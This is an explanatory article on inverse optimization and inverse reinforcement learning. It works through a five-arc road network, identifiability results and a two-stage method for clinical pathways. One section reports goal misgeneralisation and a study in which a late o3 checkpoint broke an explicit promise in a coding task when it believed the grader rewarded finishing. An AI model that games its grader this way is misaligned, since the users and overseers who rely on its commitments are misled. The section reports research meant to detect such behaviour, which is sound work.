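# Inferring an objective from routes of mixed quality: inverse shortest paths and inverse reinforcement learning

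## Inferring costs from observed routes

Inverse optimization starts with decisions that somebody has already made and looks for an objective, such as the quickest journey, under which they are the best available, or close to it. This reverses ordinary optimization, which computes the best decision for a given objective. Operations researchers use inverse optimization to estimate the preferences behind driving routes, medical treatments and electricity use. A related method in artificial intelligence, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), infers what a person, an animal or a machine is pursuing. Both methods are easiest to justify when every decision in the data was a good one. Real records mix expert recommendations with slips, bad habits and bad luck, and how much of an objective anyone can recover from them is an open question.

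### A network with five arcs

A network consists of nodes, such as junctions, and arcs, which are one-way links between nodes. Each arc has an arc cost, a number that may represent time, money, risk or some combination of them. A route is a sequence of connected arcs, and its cost is the sum of its arc costs. The forward problem is to find the lowest-cost route when the arc costs are known.

A small example network has four nodes, S (the start), A, B and E (the end), and five arcs with these costs: SA 2, SB 4, AB 1, AE 5 and BE 2. Three routes lead from S to E: S-A-E costs 7, S-A-B-E costs 5 and S-B-E costs 6. The best route is therefore S-A-B-E.

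A city has too many routes to list, so algorithms work backwards from the destination. Zimmermann and Frejinger (2020) give the rule in *A tutorial on recursive models for analyzing and predicting path choice behavior*. Each arc leaving a node has a total, which is the arc's cost plus the best cost from the node it leads to, and the smallest total is the best cost from the starting node. The best cost from B to E is 2. From A it is 3, the smaller of 5 (straight to E) and 1 + 2 (through B). From S it is 5, the smaller of 2 + 3 (through A) and 4 + 2 (through B).

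The inverse shortest-path problem hides the costs and shows the route. Suppose a traveller takes S-A-B-E, and suppose that she always takes a cheapest route. Writing each arc's name for its cost, two inequalities must hold:

- AB + BE ≤ AE, or she would have gone straight from A to E;
- SA + AB ≤ SB, or she would have gone straight from S to B.

All the non-negative costs that satisfy both make up the feasible set. The true costs are in it, along with infinitely many others.

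The traveller is the demonstrator, the person whose behaviour the analyst observes. The assumption that she always takes a lowest-cost route is the behavioural model, the rule that links her objective to her behaviour. Without such a rule, the analyst could infer nothing about costs from a route. A weaker rule might let her take a route that costs slightly more than the best one. The usual measure of this excess is the optimality gap, the cost of her route minus the cost of the best one. Under the costs above, S-B-E has a gap of 1 and S-A-E a gap of 2.

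### Where the inverse problem came from

Ahuja and Orlin (2001), in *Inverse Optimization*, credit geophysicists with first studying inverse problems, and trace optimization researchers' interest to Burton and Toint (1992), *On an instance of the inverse shortest paths problem*. Burton and Toint began with traffic, where planners' estimates of what each road costs a driver often differ from the driver's own. They take some routes that drivers use and find the smallest changes to the planners' estimates that make those routes the lowest-cost ones.

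Their other example was seismic tomography. Geologists divide a zone of rock into cells, and the cost of an arc is the time a wave takes to pass from one cell to the next. After an earthquake, stations on the surface record when the waves arrive, and geologists use these arrival times to try to reconstruct the crossing times between cells.

The two examples are less alike than their shared mathematics suggests. A seismic wave follows the quickest path, and the crossing times are physical quantities that exist whether or not anyone infers them. A driver can misjudge routes, and she may not have a number in mind for every road.

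Suppose the costs given above are the planners' estimates, and drivers take S-B-E, which costs 6 under those estimates when another route costs 5. Burton and Toint's algorithm computes the cheapest routes under the current costs and looks for a stretch where the observed route leaves the cheapest one and later rejoins it. Here the observed route goes directly from S to B at a cost of 4, while the cheapest goes through A at a cost of 3. The algorithm adds the constraint that the observed stretch must cost no more than the alternative, recomputes the costs, and repeats until it finds no further violation. Because it minimises the sum of squared changes, it spreads the correction evenly, lowering SB by ⅓ and raising SA and AB by ⅓ each. Both routes now cost 5⅔.

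Ahuja and Orlin moved from routes to linear programs, a large class of problems with linear objectives and constraints that includes shortest paths. They proved that the inverse of a linear program is also a linear program if the change in costs is measured by the sum of the absolute changes or by the largest single change. For shortest paths and the unweighted sum of absolute changes, solving the forward problem is enough. The best cost from S to B is 3 and SB costs 4, so the analyst lowers SB to 3 and changes nothing else. The even spread is equally good by this measure, since its three changes of one third also add up to 1. Both calculations use the same drivers and prior estimates, and their answers differ because the analyst chose a different way to measure change.

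Some of Ahuja and Orlin's applications involve no inference. For example, a planner who wants traffic to follow a certain pattern can solve the same equations to set tolls. Chan, Mahmood and Zhu (2021), in their review *Inverse Optimization*, call these design problems and separate them from estimation problems, where the costs are supposed to describe how somebody really decides. An answer can be false only in estimation, because a design problem has no true costs to recover.

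Meanwhile Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, had posed the same question in terms of reinforcement learning. There, an agent in a given state takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state, possibly at random. It tries to collect as much reward as it can over time, and its policy is its rule for acting in each state. IRL is the problem of finding the reward function the agent is maximizing, given its policy or a finite set of its trajectories. In a road network, a node is a state, choosing an arc is an action, the reward is the negative of the arc cost, and E is a state where the journey stops. The road network is the special case in which the state and action determine the next state.

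Ng and Russell, like Burton and Toint, assumed optimal behaviour. Chan and colleagues call inverse optimization of this kind classical. The later data-driven approach does not require a perfect fit and instead penalises misfit, for instance by minimising the total optimality gap. Chan and colleagues say it is needed because measurements can be noisy, behaviour can be inconsistent, and some circumstances may be hidden from the analyst. A method that handles one of these problems well may do badly with another.

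### How routes come to be of mixed quality

Some routes are prescribed. In medicine, a clinical pathway is a standard sequence of steps that a panel of specialists sets for treating a disease. *Newton-type algorithms for inverse optimization I* (Bérczi, Mendoza-Cadena and Varga, 2023) describes the corresponding network, in which the nodes are activities a patient can undertake and the arcs are moves from one activity to the next, and notes that real patients often stray from the pathway. A prescribed route like this is a reference route, and an analyst may give it priority over the routes patients took, as one study of colon cancer patients does. This is a judgement about whom to believe, since a panel can be out of date, and these pathways aim to reduce waiting times and the cost of care as well as to improve survival.

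*Random error.* Suppose that of ten travellers, six take S-A-B-E, three take S-B-E and one takes S-A-E. If an analyst assumes that all ten chose a lowest-cost route, the three routes must tie, so SA + AB = SB and AB + BE = AE. These costs fit every traveller perfectly but don't reflect the majority's preference for S-A-B-E. More generally, Zimmermann and Frejinger warn that with noisy data there may be no costs that make every route optimal, or only uninformative ones such as zero everywhere. A behavioural model of noisy optimality, which assumes that people take lower-cost routes more often but not always, can use how often each route was taken. If the noise is of the assumed kind, data from more travellers improve the estimate.

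*Systematic error.* Now suppose that a misprinted map gives the cost of AB as 3 instead of 1. Everyone who trusts the map takes S-B-E, which costs 6, because both alternatives appear to cost 7. After observing a thousand such travellers, the analyst concludes that SB costs no more than SA and AB together, when it actually costs one more. More data from readers of the same map would only make the analyst more confident. The problem is misspecification, a mismatch between the assumed model of behaviour and how the demonstrator actually behaves. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) point out that most work on IRL assumes that people discount the future at a constant rate and are indifferent to risk, although behavioural research contradicts both assumptions. They do not expect any realistic model to be free of misspecification,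 so they ask how much of it an inference can tolerate.

*Skill.* A newcomer who has never heard of AB will also take S-B-E, and he has chosen correctly between the two routes he knows. A local takes S-A-B-E. An analyst who can tell them apart will rely on the local. Otherwise, the analyst must infer both the costs and who is competent from the same few routes. Differences in taste make this harder, since a third driver may know AB well and dislike it. Hasada and Honma (2026) encountered this problem in *Jointly Recovering Destination Attractiveness and Spatial Preference Segments from Observed Tours*, which uses 2,931 holiday car tours in Hokkaido. No single set of costs can make every tour optimal when travellers want different things, so their method sorts the tours into groups, estimates separate values for each group, and treats the remaining optimality gaps as error. This is sensible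 for holidaymakers but would be a poor way to compare novice and experienced surgeons, because it would treat incompetence as a preference.

*Outcomes.* Sometimes the analyst knows only the outcome of a route, such as that the driver arrived late or the patient died. An outcome label resembles a grade, but it depends on more than the route. The driver may have been late because a lorry broke down on BE, and a patient with an advanced tumour may die after faultless treatment. Worse, doctors choose different routes for sicker patients, so bad outcomes can be more common on a route that did no harm.

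### Three senses of "recover"

Whether a method succeeds with data like these depends on what it has to produce. The table shows four sets of costs for the five arcs, all of which make S-A-B-E the lowest-cost route.

| Costs | SA | SB | AB | AE | BE | S-A-E | S-A-B-E | S-B-E | Best route if AB closes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 5 | 6 | S-B-E |
| Shifted at A | 3 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 7 | 5 | 6 | S-B-E |
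| Doubled | 4 | 8 | 2 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 10 | 12 | S-B-E |
| Predictive only | 1 | 9 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 7 | 3 | 10 | S-A-E |

Exact recovery means finding the top row. A geologist needs exact recovery because a crossing time that is off by a factor of two is wrong.

Recovery up to equivalence accepts any costs that differ from the true ones only in ways that never alter behaviour. Adding 1 to the arc into A and taking 1 off the arcs out of it changes no route's total. In IRL this is potential shaping, which *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) defines as follows: a reward R₂ is a shaped version of R₁ if

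R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s is the present state, a the action, s′ the next state, γ the discount factor, and Φ a function that gives each state a number, with zero at the end. With γ = 1, a potential of −1 at A and 0 elsewhere produces the shifted row.

Doubling every cost is also harmless if the demonstrator is exactly optimal and nothing new enters the network. But a new toll can make the forecast wrong. With a toll of 1.5 on AB, the true cost of S-A-B-E rises to 6.5, so the traveller switches to S-B-E at 6. Under the doubled costs, S-A-B-E rises to 11.5, still below 12 for S-B-E, so she is predicted to stay. Hasada and Honma avoid this problem by entering travel costs in money with a fixed weight, which sets the scale.

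Identifiability is how far unlimited data could narrow down the objective, and it depends on the behavioural model. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies demonstrators who favour better actions without always taking the best (entropy-regularised IRL). It proves that, with the environment fixed, their rewards are identifiable only up to potential shaping and changes to cases they never reach. If the amount of randomness is fixed in advance, the data can distinguish a reward from its double, because the frequency of demonstrators' mistakes shows how much the differences between actions matter to them.

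Predictive recovery requires only that the costs reproduce the behaviour. The costs in the bottom row do so until AB closes, and then they predict the wrong detour. Reproducing behaviour can be enough for copying a skill. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) showed that their algorithm performs nearly as well as the expert, measured by the expert's unknown reward, even though it may never find that reward. Skalse and Abate argue that false preferences are acceptable for imitation if they help it, but not for understanding a demonstrator's motives.

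### Training reward and pursued objective

For an AI system, the objective to recover could be either the training reward, which is the score its developers used to shape it, or the pursued objective, which is the one its behaviour serves after training. The two can differ. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an agent whose developers trained it to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. This is usually called goal misgeneralisation, and *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that it can occur when training approximately maximises expected reward.

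This problem can occur even in the five-arc network, where a system trained to minimise cost and one that has learned to favour visiting every node both take S-A-B-E. Observing that route repeatedly cannot distinguish them. Adding the toll of 1.5 to AB can, because the first system switches to S-B-E while the second still takes S-A-B-E.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, did something similar with language models. A model that pursues the judgement of its grader (the automated process that scores its answers) behaves like one that pursues what the developers intended, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. So the researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, changed what the models believed about the grader by training copies of a model on invented documents. One set stated that the grader rewards finishing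 the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other stated the reverse. In a coding task where finishing meant breaking an explicit promise, a late checkpoint of OpenAI's o3, from a training run without safety training, broke the promise 87% of the time after the first set and 9% after the second. For an earlier checkpoint the figures were 40% and 24%. The experiment measures how much behaviour depends on one belief, not the full objective, but it can reveal a difference that observing the same models without changing their beliefs could have missed.

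The distinction also complicates testing an inverse method on a trained system, where the training reward is the obvious standard for comparison. If the inferred reward differs from the training reward, the method may have failed or the system may have learned a different objective, and the comparison alone is not enough to determine which.

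## What optimal routes prove about arc costs

An inverse method can fail to recover an objective even when the demonstrator is perfect. Suppose a traveller knows every road, makes no mistakes and always takes a lowest-cost route, and the analyst knows this. Her routes still leave most of her arc costs undetermined. We can use linear programming to work out exactly what a route reveals about the costs.

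### Node prices

A linear program describes a route by its flows: an arc has flow 1 if the route uses it and 0 if not. On the five-arc network the traveller picks non-negative flows that minimise total cost, subject to one balance condition for each node except E:

- at S, x(SA) + x(SB) = 1, because one traveller sets out;
- at A, x(AB) + x(AE) − x(SA) = 0, because whoever arrives must leave;
- at B, x(BE) − x(SB) − x(AB) = 0, for the same reason.

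The condition for E follows from the other three, so the matrix form omits it. The traveller minimises c′x subject to **A**x = b, where c lists the arc costs and the matrix **A** (bold to distinguish it from node A) contains the +1s and −1s of the three remaining conditions.

Every linear program has a companion problem, its dual. The dual of a shortest-path problem gives each node a price p, with p(E) = 0, and requires that along every arc from i to j

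p(i) − p(j) ≤ the cost of the arc.

Within these limits it makes p(S) as high as possible. A node's price is a lower bound on the cost of getting from that node to E. For the costs in the first section (SA 2, SB 4, AB 1, AE 5, BE 2), the highest possible prices are 5 at S, 3 at A and 2 at B, the same numbers that came from working backwards from E.

Adding up the inequality along a route shows why prices are useful. The price of each node on the way appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the left side collapses to p(S), and no route can cost less than that. A route that costs exactly p(S) must therefore be a cheapest one. This happens when the price drop equals the cost on every arc of the route. Conversely, if a route is cheapest, the best remaining costs from each node are prices of this kind. A route is therefore optimal if and only if some set of node prices satisfies two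 conditions:

- the price drop is at most the arc cost on every arc (dual feasibility);
- the two are equal on every arc the route uses (complementary slackness).

The earliest inverse methods compared the observed decision with every alternative. Ahuja and Orlin instead used the two conditions, which give one inequality per arc. A grid of ten by ten blocks with one-way streets has 184,756 routes from corner to corner but only 220 arcs. The inequalities are linear in the costs and the prices, which are both unknown in the inverse problem.

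### Two travellers on the same route

Now let the observed route be S-A-E. Complementary slackness fixes p(A) = AE and p(S) = SA + AE, and leaves only the price of B free. The other three arcs require that p(B) be at most BE, at least AE − AB, and at least SA + AE − SB. Such a price exists exactly when

- AE ≤ AB + BE, and
- SA + AE ≤ SB + BE.

The observation proves only that S-A-E costs no more than S-A-B-E and no more than S-B-E. Here are two travellers, Mira and Tom, whose arc costs satisfy both inequalities.

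| Traveller | SA | SB | AB | AE | BE | S-A-E | S-A-B-E | S-B-E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mira | 2 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Tom | 8 | 9 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 9 | 16 | 11 |

Tom and Mira take the same route from S to E while the road from A to E is open, even though Tom finds the road from S to A four times as costly as Mira does and the road from A to E a third as costly. If AE closes, Mira will take S-A-B-E and Tom will take S-B-E.

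Observing someone's optimal choices repeatedly in the same problem does not narrow down her costs. *Pooled Inverse Optimization* (Ahmadi, Ganjkhanloo and Ghobadi, 2026) studies a decision-maker who faces the same problem many times, such as a patient who records what she eats each day. If her costs come from a continuous distribution and her options are bounded, she has a single best decision with probability one. The costs that make this decision best form a full-dimensional cone. A cone contains every positive multiple of its members, and "full-dimensional" means that some costs in it can change slightly in any direction without leaving it. For example, Mira would still take S-A-E if all five of her costs changed by half a unit, up or down. The cone depends only on the decision, so seeing the same decision again cannot shrink it. When the records are noisy, repeated observations help only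 to locate the decision. With K records, Ahmadi and colleagues bound the expected error in the decision by 2σ/√K, where σ measures the size of the noise.

The analyst would learn more from an exact tie. If Mira were indifferent between S-A-E and S-B-E and took both, one of the inequalities would become an equation. But if costs follow a continuous distribution, exact ties have probability zero.

### Zero costs, scale and shifts

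The first section covered some of the remaining ambiguity. Zero costs fit any route, and multiplying Mira's costs by ten does not change her choice.

The shift at A was also a case of something more general. Pick any number q for each node and replace the cost of each arc from i to j by

cost + q(j) − q(i).

Along a route, the values of q at intermediate nodes cancel, so the cost of every route from S to E changes by the same amount, q(E) − q(S). The shift at A had q(A) = 1 and q = 0 elsewhere. Setting q to 7 at S, 4 at A, 3 at B and 0 at E changes Mira's arc costs to SA −1, SB 1, AB 0, AE −1 and BE 1. The cost of each of her routes falls by 7, so their order stays the same.

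The same operation can make the zero solution look like real travel costs. If we start with zero costs and assign the numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3 to S, A, B and E, we get SA 1, SB 2, AB 1, AE 2 and BE 1. Every route then costs 3, so these costs fit any traveller perfectly, and an algorithm that only minimises the optimality gap might well return them.

In *An Inverse Optimization Approach to Measuring Clinical Pathway Concordance*, Chan, Eberg and colleagues (2019) infer the costs of steps in cancer care from many recommended routes at once, so they had to exclude such solutions. The first of their two conditions is that the largest cost, ignoring signs, equals 1. This rules out the zero solution and fixes the scale, but it makes the problem non-convex, so they split it into two easier problems per arc, one with that arc's cost set to 1 and the other with it set to −1. However, the disguised zero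 solution meets this condition once all its costs are halved.

The second condition, **A**c = 0, removes it. Written out for the five arcs, the condition is

SA + SB = 0, AB + AE = SA, BE = SB + AB.

The arc costs must form a circulation, meaning that at each node the outgoing costs and the incoming costs have the same total. Every list of arc costs splits in exactly one way into a circulation and a shift computed from numbers assigned to the nodes, and the two parts are perpendicular. The condition removes the shift and leaves the circulation unchanged. The disguised zero solution is all shift, so the condition reduces it to zero, which cannot be scaled up to 1.

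With both conditions applied, Mira's costs are −1, 1, 0, −1 and 1, in the order of the table, and Tom's are ⅓, −⅓, 1, −⅔ and ⅔. Negative costs are unavoidable here, since SA and SB must sum to zero. Chan, Eberg and colleagues accept them because a step in a patient's care can count for or against agreement with the recommendations. A single arc cost now means very little, because the conditions preserve only comparisons between whole routes. For example, Mira originally found AE more costly than SA, but their normalised costs are equal.

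Only the extra costs of S-A-B-E and S-B-E over S-A-E matter for a trip from S to E. These are 2 and 4 for Mira, and 7 and 2 for Tom. The five arc costs have five degrees of freedom. The shifts account for three, the scale for one, and the ratio of the two extra costs for the last. Observing S-A-E leaves that ratio entirely open. The circulations form a plane, and those that make S-A-E cheapest fill a wedge of about 125 degrees out of 360. The first observation of S-A-E therefore excludes roughly two thirds of the possible directions, and later observations of it exclude no more.

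Normalization can also make an answer look more certain than it is. Ahmadi and colleagues give an example with two costs in which a two-dimensional cone of cost vectors is consistent with the decision. If the analyst requires the costs to be non-negative and sum to 1, only (1, 0) remains. The answer is unique because the analyst assumed that no cost is negative, so it is only as credible as that assumption.

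Much of the leftover ambiguity doesn't affect the choice of route. Bennouna, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *Data Informativeness in Linear Optimization under Uncertainty*, consider a city that wants the cheapest route for a subway line and must decide in advance which stretches to survey. They prove that a set of measurements is enough to find the best decision if and only if, together with prior knowledge, it captures every direction of cost that could change that decision. On the five-arc network, measuring the two extra costs would be enough, and the other three dimensions are irrelevant. However, a planner who has no prior knowledge and can survey only single arcs must survey all five.

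### Starting from a prior guess

Older inverse methods, such as Burton and Toint's, didn't need **A**c = 0. Chan, Eberg and colleagues suggest that staying close to a prior estimate discourages solutions that give every route the same cost. The prior also determines everything the data leave open.

Under the planners' estimates from the first section, S-A-E costs 7, S-A-B-E costs 5 and S-B-E costs 6. If drivers use S-A-E, Burton and Toint's least-squares rule raises the costs of AB and BE by ⅔ each and lowers the cost of AE by ⅔. S-A-E and S-A-B-E then both cost 6⅓, and S-B-E costs 6⅔. If the planners had started from Tom's costs, the rule would have changed nothing, because S-A-E is already optimal under them. The same observed route can therefore lead to quite different inferred costs, depending on the starting estimates.

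The correction of ⅔ on three arcs is a circulation, so the part of the estimates that consists of node shifts comes unchanged from the prior. This is an advantage if the prior is based on measured travel times. If the prior was a guess, no route from S to E could reveal errors in that part.

The least-squares rule also stops adjusting the costs as soon as S-A-E ties with the closest alternative, so the fitted costs can't predict which of the two routes the next driver will take. Some newer methods instead choose a point deep inside the cone. Another option is to use further data to choose among the consistent costs, as Chan, Eberg and colleagues do with patients' survival.

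### The same ambiguity in rewards

In IRL the node shift becomes potential shaping. Over a trajectory the discounted terms cancel in the same way, leaving minus the potential Φ of the first state plus a term for the last state. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that in tasks that end, the last term must not depend on the agent's actions. Setting Φ to zero at every terminal state ensures this. Shaping then changes the return of every policy from a given start state by the same amount. An agent can collect positive shaping rewards on individual steps of a loop, but it cannot raise its total shaping reward by going round.

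By a theorem that Ng and colleagues published in 1999, potential shaping is essentially the only change of this kind that is safe in all environments. "Essentially" allows for rescaling the reward and adding a constant. In one known environment many more changes are safe, and Skalse and Abate describe them all. Choose any number ψ(s) for each state. A reward R has the same optimal actions as the true one if and only if, for some choice of ψ,

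E[R(s, a, s′) + γψ(s′)] ≤ ψ(s),

with equality exactly when a is optimal. Without chance or discounting, and with R as minus the arc cost and ψ as minus the node price, this is the pair of conditions from linear programming. The one difference is that Skalse and Abate assume the analyst sees every optimal action, so that any action the demonstrator avoids must be strictly worse.

An optimal policy therefore shows which policies are best but generally not how the others rank. Skalse and Abate prove that the full ranking cannot be inferred from it in any environment except one with a single state and two actions, although particular policies can be exceptions. Mira and Tom, for example, rank their second and third choices in opposite orders.

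Demonstrators who make mistakes can reveal more, as the first section noted. A Boltzmann-rational traveller chooses an action with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the value of taking the action and then continuing optimally, and β sets how reliably she picks the better one. With β = 1, the odds that she prefers AE to AB when standing at A are e raised to the extra cost of going through B:

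| Traveller | Odds of AE over AB, at A | Odds of SA over SB, at S |
|---|---|---|
| Mira | e² ≈ 7 to 1 | e⁴ ≈ 55 to 1 |
| Tom | e⁷ ≈ 1,100 to 1 | e² ≈ 7 to 1 |

Taking logarithms recovers the extra costs, which are 2 and 4 for Mira and 7 and 2 for Tom. A perfect traveller's routes would have shown the analyst only the signs of these costs.

Skalse and Abate prove that Boltzmann-rational policies, like the entropy-maximising ones in the first section, determine the reward up to potential shaping and changes that do not affect the expected reward of any action. This is enough to rank all policies in the environment, provided the analyst has the right behavioural model. A later section covers the case where the model is wrong.

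Even so, the shifts remain. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show that for an entropy-maximising policy the analyst can choose any value for each state, and each set of values gives exactly one reward function consistent with the policy. They explain that with n states and k actions in each, there are nk rewards to find, but the policy gives only n(k − 1) independent numbers because the action probabilities in each state sum to one. That leaves n unknowns, one per state. Likewise, the road network has five costs, and the choices at S and A give two independent probabilities, which leaves three unknowns, one each for S, A and B.

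### More trips and more environments

Unlike a repeat of the same trip, a different trip can narrow the range of possible arc costs. If both travellers go from S to B, Mira goes through A, which costs her 3, because the direct road would cost her 5. Tom takes the direct road, which costs him 9, because going through A would cost him 14. This trip distinguishes the two travellers and narrows the 125-degree wedge to about 71 degrees for Mira and 55 for Tom. It also shows which route each will take if AE closes. A trip from A to E would add nothing, because anyone who takes S-A-E has already shown that she prefers AE to going through B.

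More origins and destinations tighten the inequalities, but they never reveal a node shift, because the shift adds the same amount to every route between a given pair of end points. Revealing it requires varying something else about the problem.

Cao and colleagues prove that observing behaviour under the same reward with two discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, can determine that reward up to a constant. Shaping depends on the discount factor, so a change of reward that leaves behaviour untouched at γ = 0.9 will usually alter it at γ = 0.5. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the exact test for two experts. Each expert adds one unknown value per state, and the analyst can recover the reward up to a constant if and only if the combined equations have rank 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of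 states. The rank is one less than the number of unknown values because the constant remains undetermined. The constant is harmless in a task that goes on for ever, because every policy collects it equally, but it would matter on the road network, where adding 1 to every arc penalises S-A-B-E, the only route with three arcs.

These results assume that the analyst knows the experts' full policies and how much randomness they prefer. They also leave open where the second environment comes from. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) lets the analyst design it. If she can set the consequences of every action, a logarithmic number of experiments recovers the reward as fully as is theoretically possible. If she must choose from a fixed list of environments, a greedy choice is close to the best. Designing the environment is more practical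 when the experts are laboratory animals or software than when they are drivers or patients.

Skalse and Abate show that observing behaviour in one environment guarantees little about a new one. They measure the distance between rewards from 0 to 1, where a small distance means that optimising one reward does little harm as judged by the other. Under the standard behavioural models, whatever the demonstrator does, the rewards that explain it can be as far apart as the scale allows after any change in the transition probabilities, however slight. The same holds for a change in the discount factor, provided that actions affect what happens next. For example, the old routes contain no information about the cost of a new road straight from S to E. The theorem allows for every conceivable reward, but an analyst who is willing to assume that a road's cost depends only on its length and toll can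 estimate the cost of the new one.

### How fast forecasts improve

That assumption also reduces the number of unknowns, and Fatemi, Maskan and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Generalization Bounds for Noiseless Inverse Optimization*, show how much this is worth. In their setting a demonstrator faces N situations drawn independently from the same distribution, such as trips between random pairs of addresses. In each she takes her unique best option, measured by d unknown weights. The analyst picks weights under which all N choices are optimal, using a rule that always gives a single answer. Then, with probability at least 1 − β, the chance that her choice in a fresh situation is not optimal under the inferred weights is at most

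(2/N)(d + log(1/β)),

as long as N is more than 2(d + log(1/β)).

The error falls in proportion to d/N, where N is the number of observed trips. Each trip constrains the weights, but about d of these constraints are enough to determine the chosen answer, and removing any of the others would not change it. A new trip is of the same kind as the observed ones, so the chance that it would have changed the answer is about d/N.

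With five weights and 95% confidence, 320 trips are enough to bring the error below 5%. If each of 10,000 arcs has its own weight, the same guarantee requires about 400,000 trips. Fatemi and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on the d/N rate by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

The bound applies to forecasts, not to the weights. In an example from the same paper, a demonstrator picks a point in a square, and her true weights are (1, −1, 2). The weights (1, 0, 0) have zero error by the definition above, because they make a whole edge of the square optimal and her choice always lies on that edge, but they don't determine where on the edge it lies. Similarly, the disguised zero solution on the road network has zero error because it makes every route optimal, so it doesn't determine which route is chosen.

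To prevent this, Fatemi and colleagues use an estimator that requires each observed choice to beat every alternative by a margin. The inferred weights then predict a single option, and the same bound applies to the chance that this option is wrong. The requirement can be met only if the cone of consistent weights has an interior, which it always does when the number of options is finite, as it is for routes without loops. In the example, (2, −2, 6) meets the requirement and predicts every choice correctly, but it does not recover the objective because it is not a multiple of (1, −1, 2).

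The guarantee also covers only new situations from the same distribution as the observed ones. If all the data are trips from S to E, it covers only trips from S to E, and Mira's costs would be mistaken for Tom's. It does not cover trips made when AE is closed. It assumes that every observed choice was optimal, with no noise. Kitaoka (2026), in *Outperformance Inverse Optimization*, notes that when some choices are suboptimal, methods that try to explain all of them as optimal produce compromise weights.

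## Putting reference routes before outcome-labelled routes

The compromise weights that Kitaoka describes come from treating every observed decision as equally good evidence. An analyst who knows more about her data can avoid this. In medicine, she may have the routes specialists recommend, as well as records of the routes patients took and whether they lived. Chan, Eberg and colleagues designed a method for this situation and applied it to stage III colon cancer in a 2022 *Management Science* paper.

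They distinguish two properties of data. *Primacy* is the priority given to each kind of data. Reference routes come first and patients' routes second, because patients often depart from the recommendations and survival depends on many things besides the route. *Alignment* is whether the costs should fit the data well or badly. Reference routes and the routes of patients who survived should have low costs, and the routes of patients who died should have high costs.

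They aim to measure how closely a health system follows its own recommendations. They do not assume that patients choose routes to minimise costs, or that those who died were maximising them. The inferred costs therefore reflect, at best, the panel's priorities, adjusted so that low cost is associated with survival, and do not estimate any patient's objective.

### The two programs

Stage one uses only the R reference routes. As in the previous section, c lists the arc costs, p the node prices and x_q the flows of reference route q. The optimality gap of that route is ε_q. Stage one chooses the costs, prices and gaps to

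minimise ε₁² + ε₂² + … + ε_R²

subject to:

- p(i) − p(j) ≤ the cost of the arc, for every arc from i to j;
- c′x_q = p(S) + ε_q, for every reference route;
- **A**c = 0, and the largest arc cost, ignoring signs, equals 1.

Minimising the gaps raises p(S) to the cost of the cheapest route. If some set of costs makes every reference route a cheapest route, stage one finds such a set and every gap is zero. Otherwise, it spreads the misfit across the routes. Chan, Forster and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Optimization on Hierarchical Networks*, apply the same two stages to breast cancer and explain that squaring discourages large gaps; one gap of 2 adds 4 to the objective, while two gaps of 1 add 2 in total.

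Stage two brings in the patients. Suppose that S of them had good outcomes and D had bad ones. (In this count S is a number, while in p(S) it is still the start node.) Let g_k be the gap of the k-th good-outcome route and h_k the gap of the k-th bad-outcome route. Stage two takes the best reference gaps from stage one, ε*_q, and chooses the costs and prices to

minimise (D/S)(g₁ + … + g_S) − (h₁ + … + h_D)

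subject to:

- all the conditions of stage one, with each ε_q fixed at ε*_q;
- the cost of each good-outcome route = p(S) + g_k;
- the cost of each bad-outcome route = p(S) + h_k.

Dividing the objective by D shows that stage two minimises the average gap of the survivors minus the average gap of the patients who died. In the colon cancer records that Chan, Eberg and colleagues used to infer costs, 506 patients survived and 257 died, so the weight makes each survivor count about half as much as each patient who died. Without it, the larger group would dominate. The weight also makes p(S) cancel, because each average subtracts it once, leaving the difference between the two groups' average route costs.

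Stage two does not square the gaps. Subtracting a squared gap would make the objective non-convex, which is a serious obstacle for solvers.

Breast cancer care has so many optional steps that a list of complete reference routes would run into the thousands. Chan, Forster and colleagues therefore divide the network into nested parts, use separate references for each part and add up the squared gaps. At every level of nesting, survivors get the same total weight as patients who died. With only one level, this is the same as the D/S rule.

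### Solving the programs

In a convex problem, any weighted average of two permitted solutions is also permitted, and a solution that no small change can improve is the best one overall. Requiring the largest arc cost to equal 1 makes the problem non-convex. For example, Mira's and Tom's normalised costs both meet the requirement, but their average does not, because its largest entry is 5/6.

Splitting the problem into two for each arc, as in the previous section, restores convexity. Each new problem fixes one arc's cost at 1 or −1 and lets the other costs take any value from −1 to 1. With n arcs, this gives 2n convex problems, and the best of their solutions solves the original problem. They are quadratic programs in stage one and linear programs in stage two. *An Ensemble Learning Framework for Model Fitting and Evaluation* (2018) uses the same split for inverse linear optimization in general.

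An analyst who already knows which arc should have the extreme cost needs to solve only one problem. Chan, Eberg and colleagues set the cost of the arc from completed chemotherapy to the end of the network to −1, because this is the best way to finish.

The price conditions also rule out negative cycles, which are closed loops with a total cost below zero. Adding up the conditions around a loop cancels every node price, so the loop's total cost must be at least zero, although single arcs on it may have negative costs. This matters in the clinical network because patients can repeat a scan or a consultation. If a loop had a negative cost, repeating it would lower the total without limit, and there would be no lowest-cost route to compare patients' routes with.

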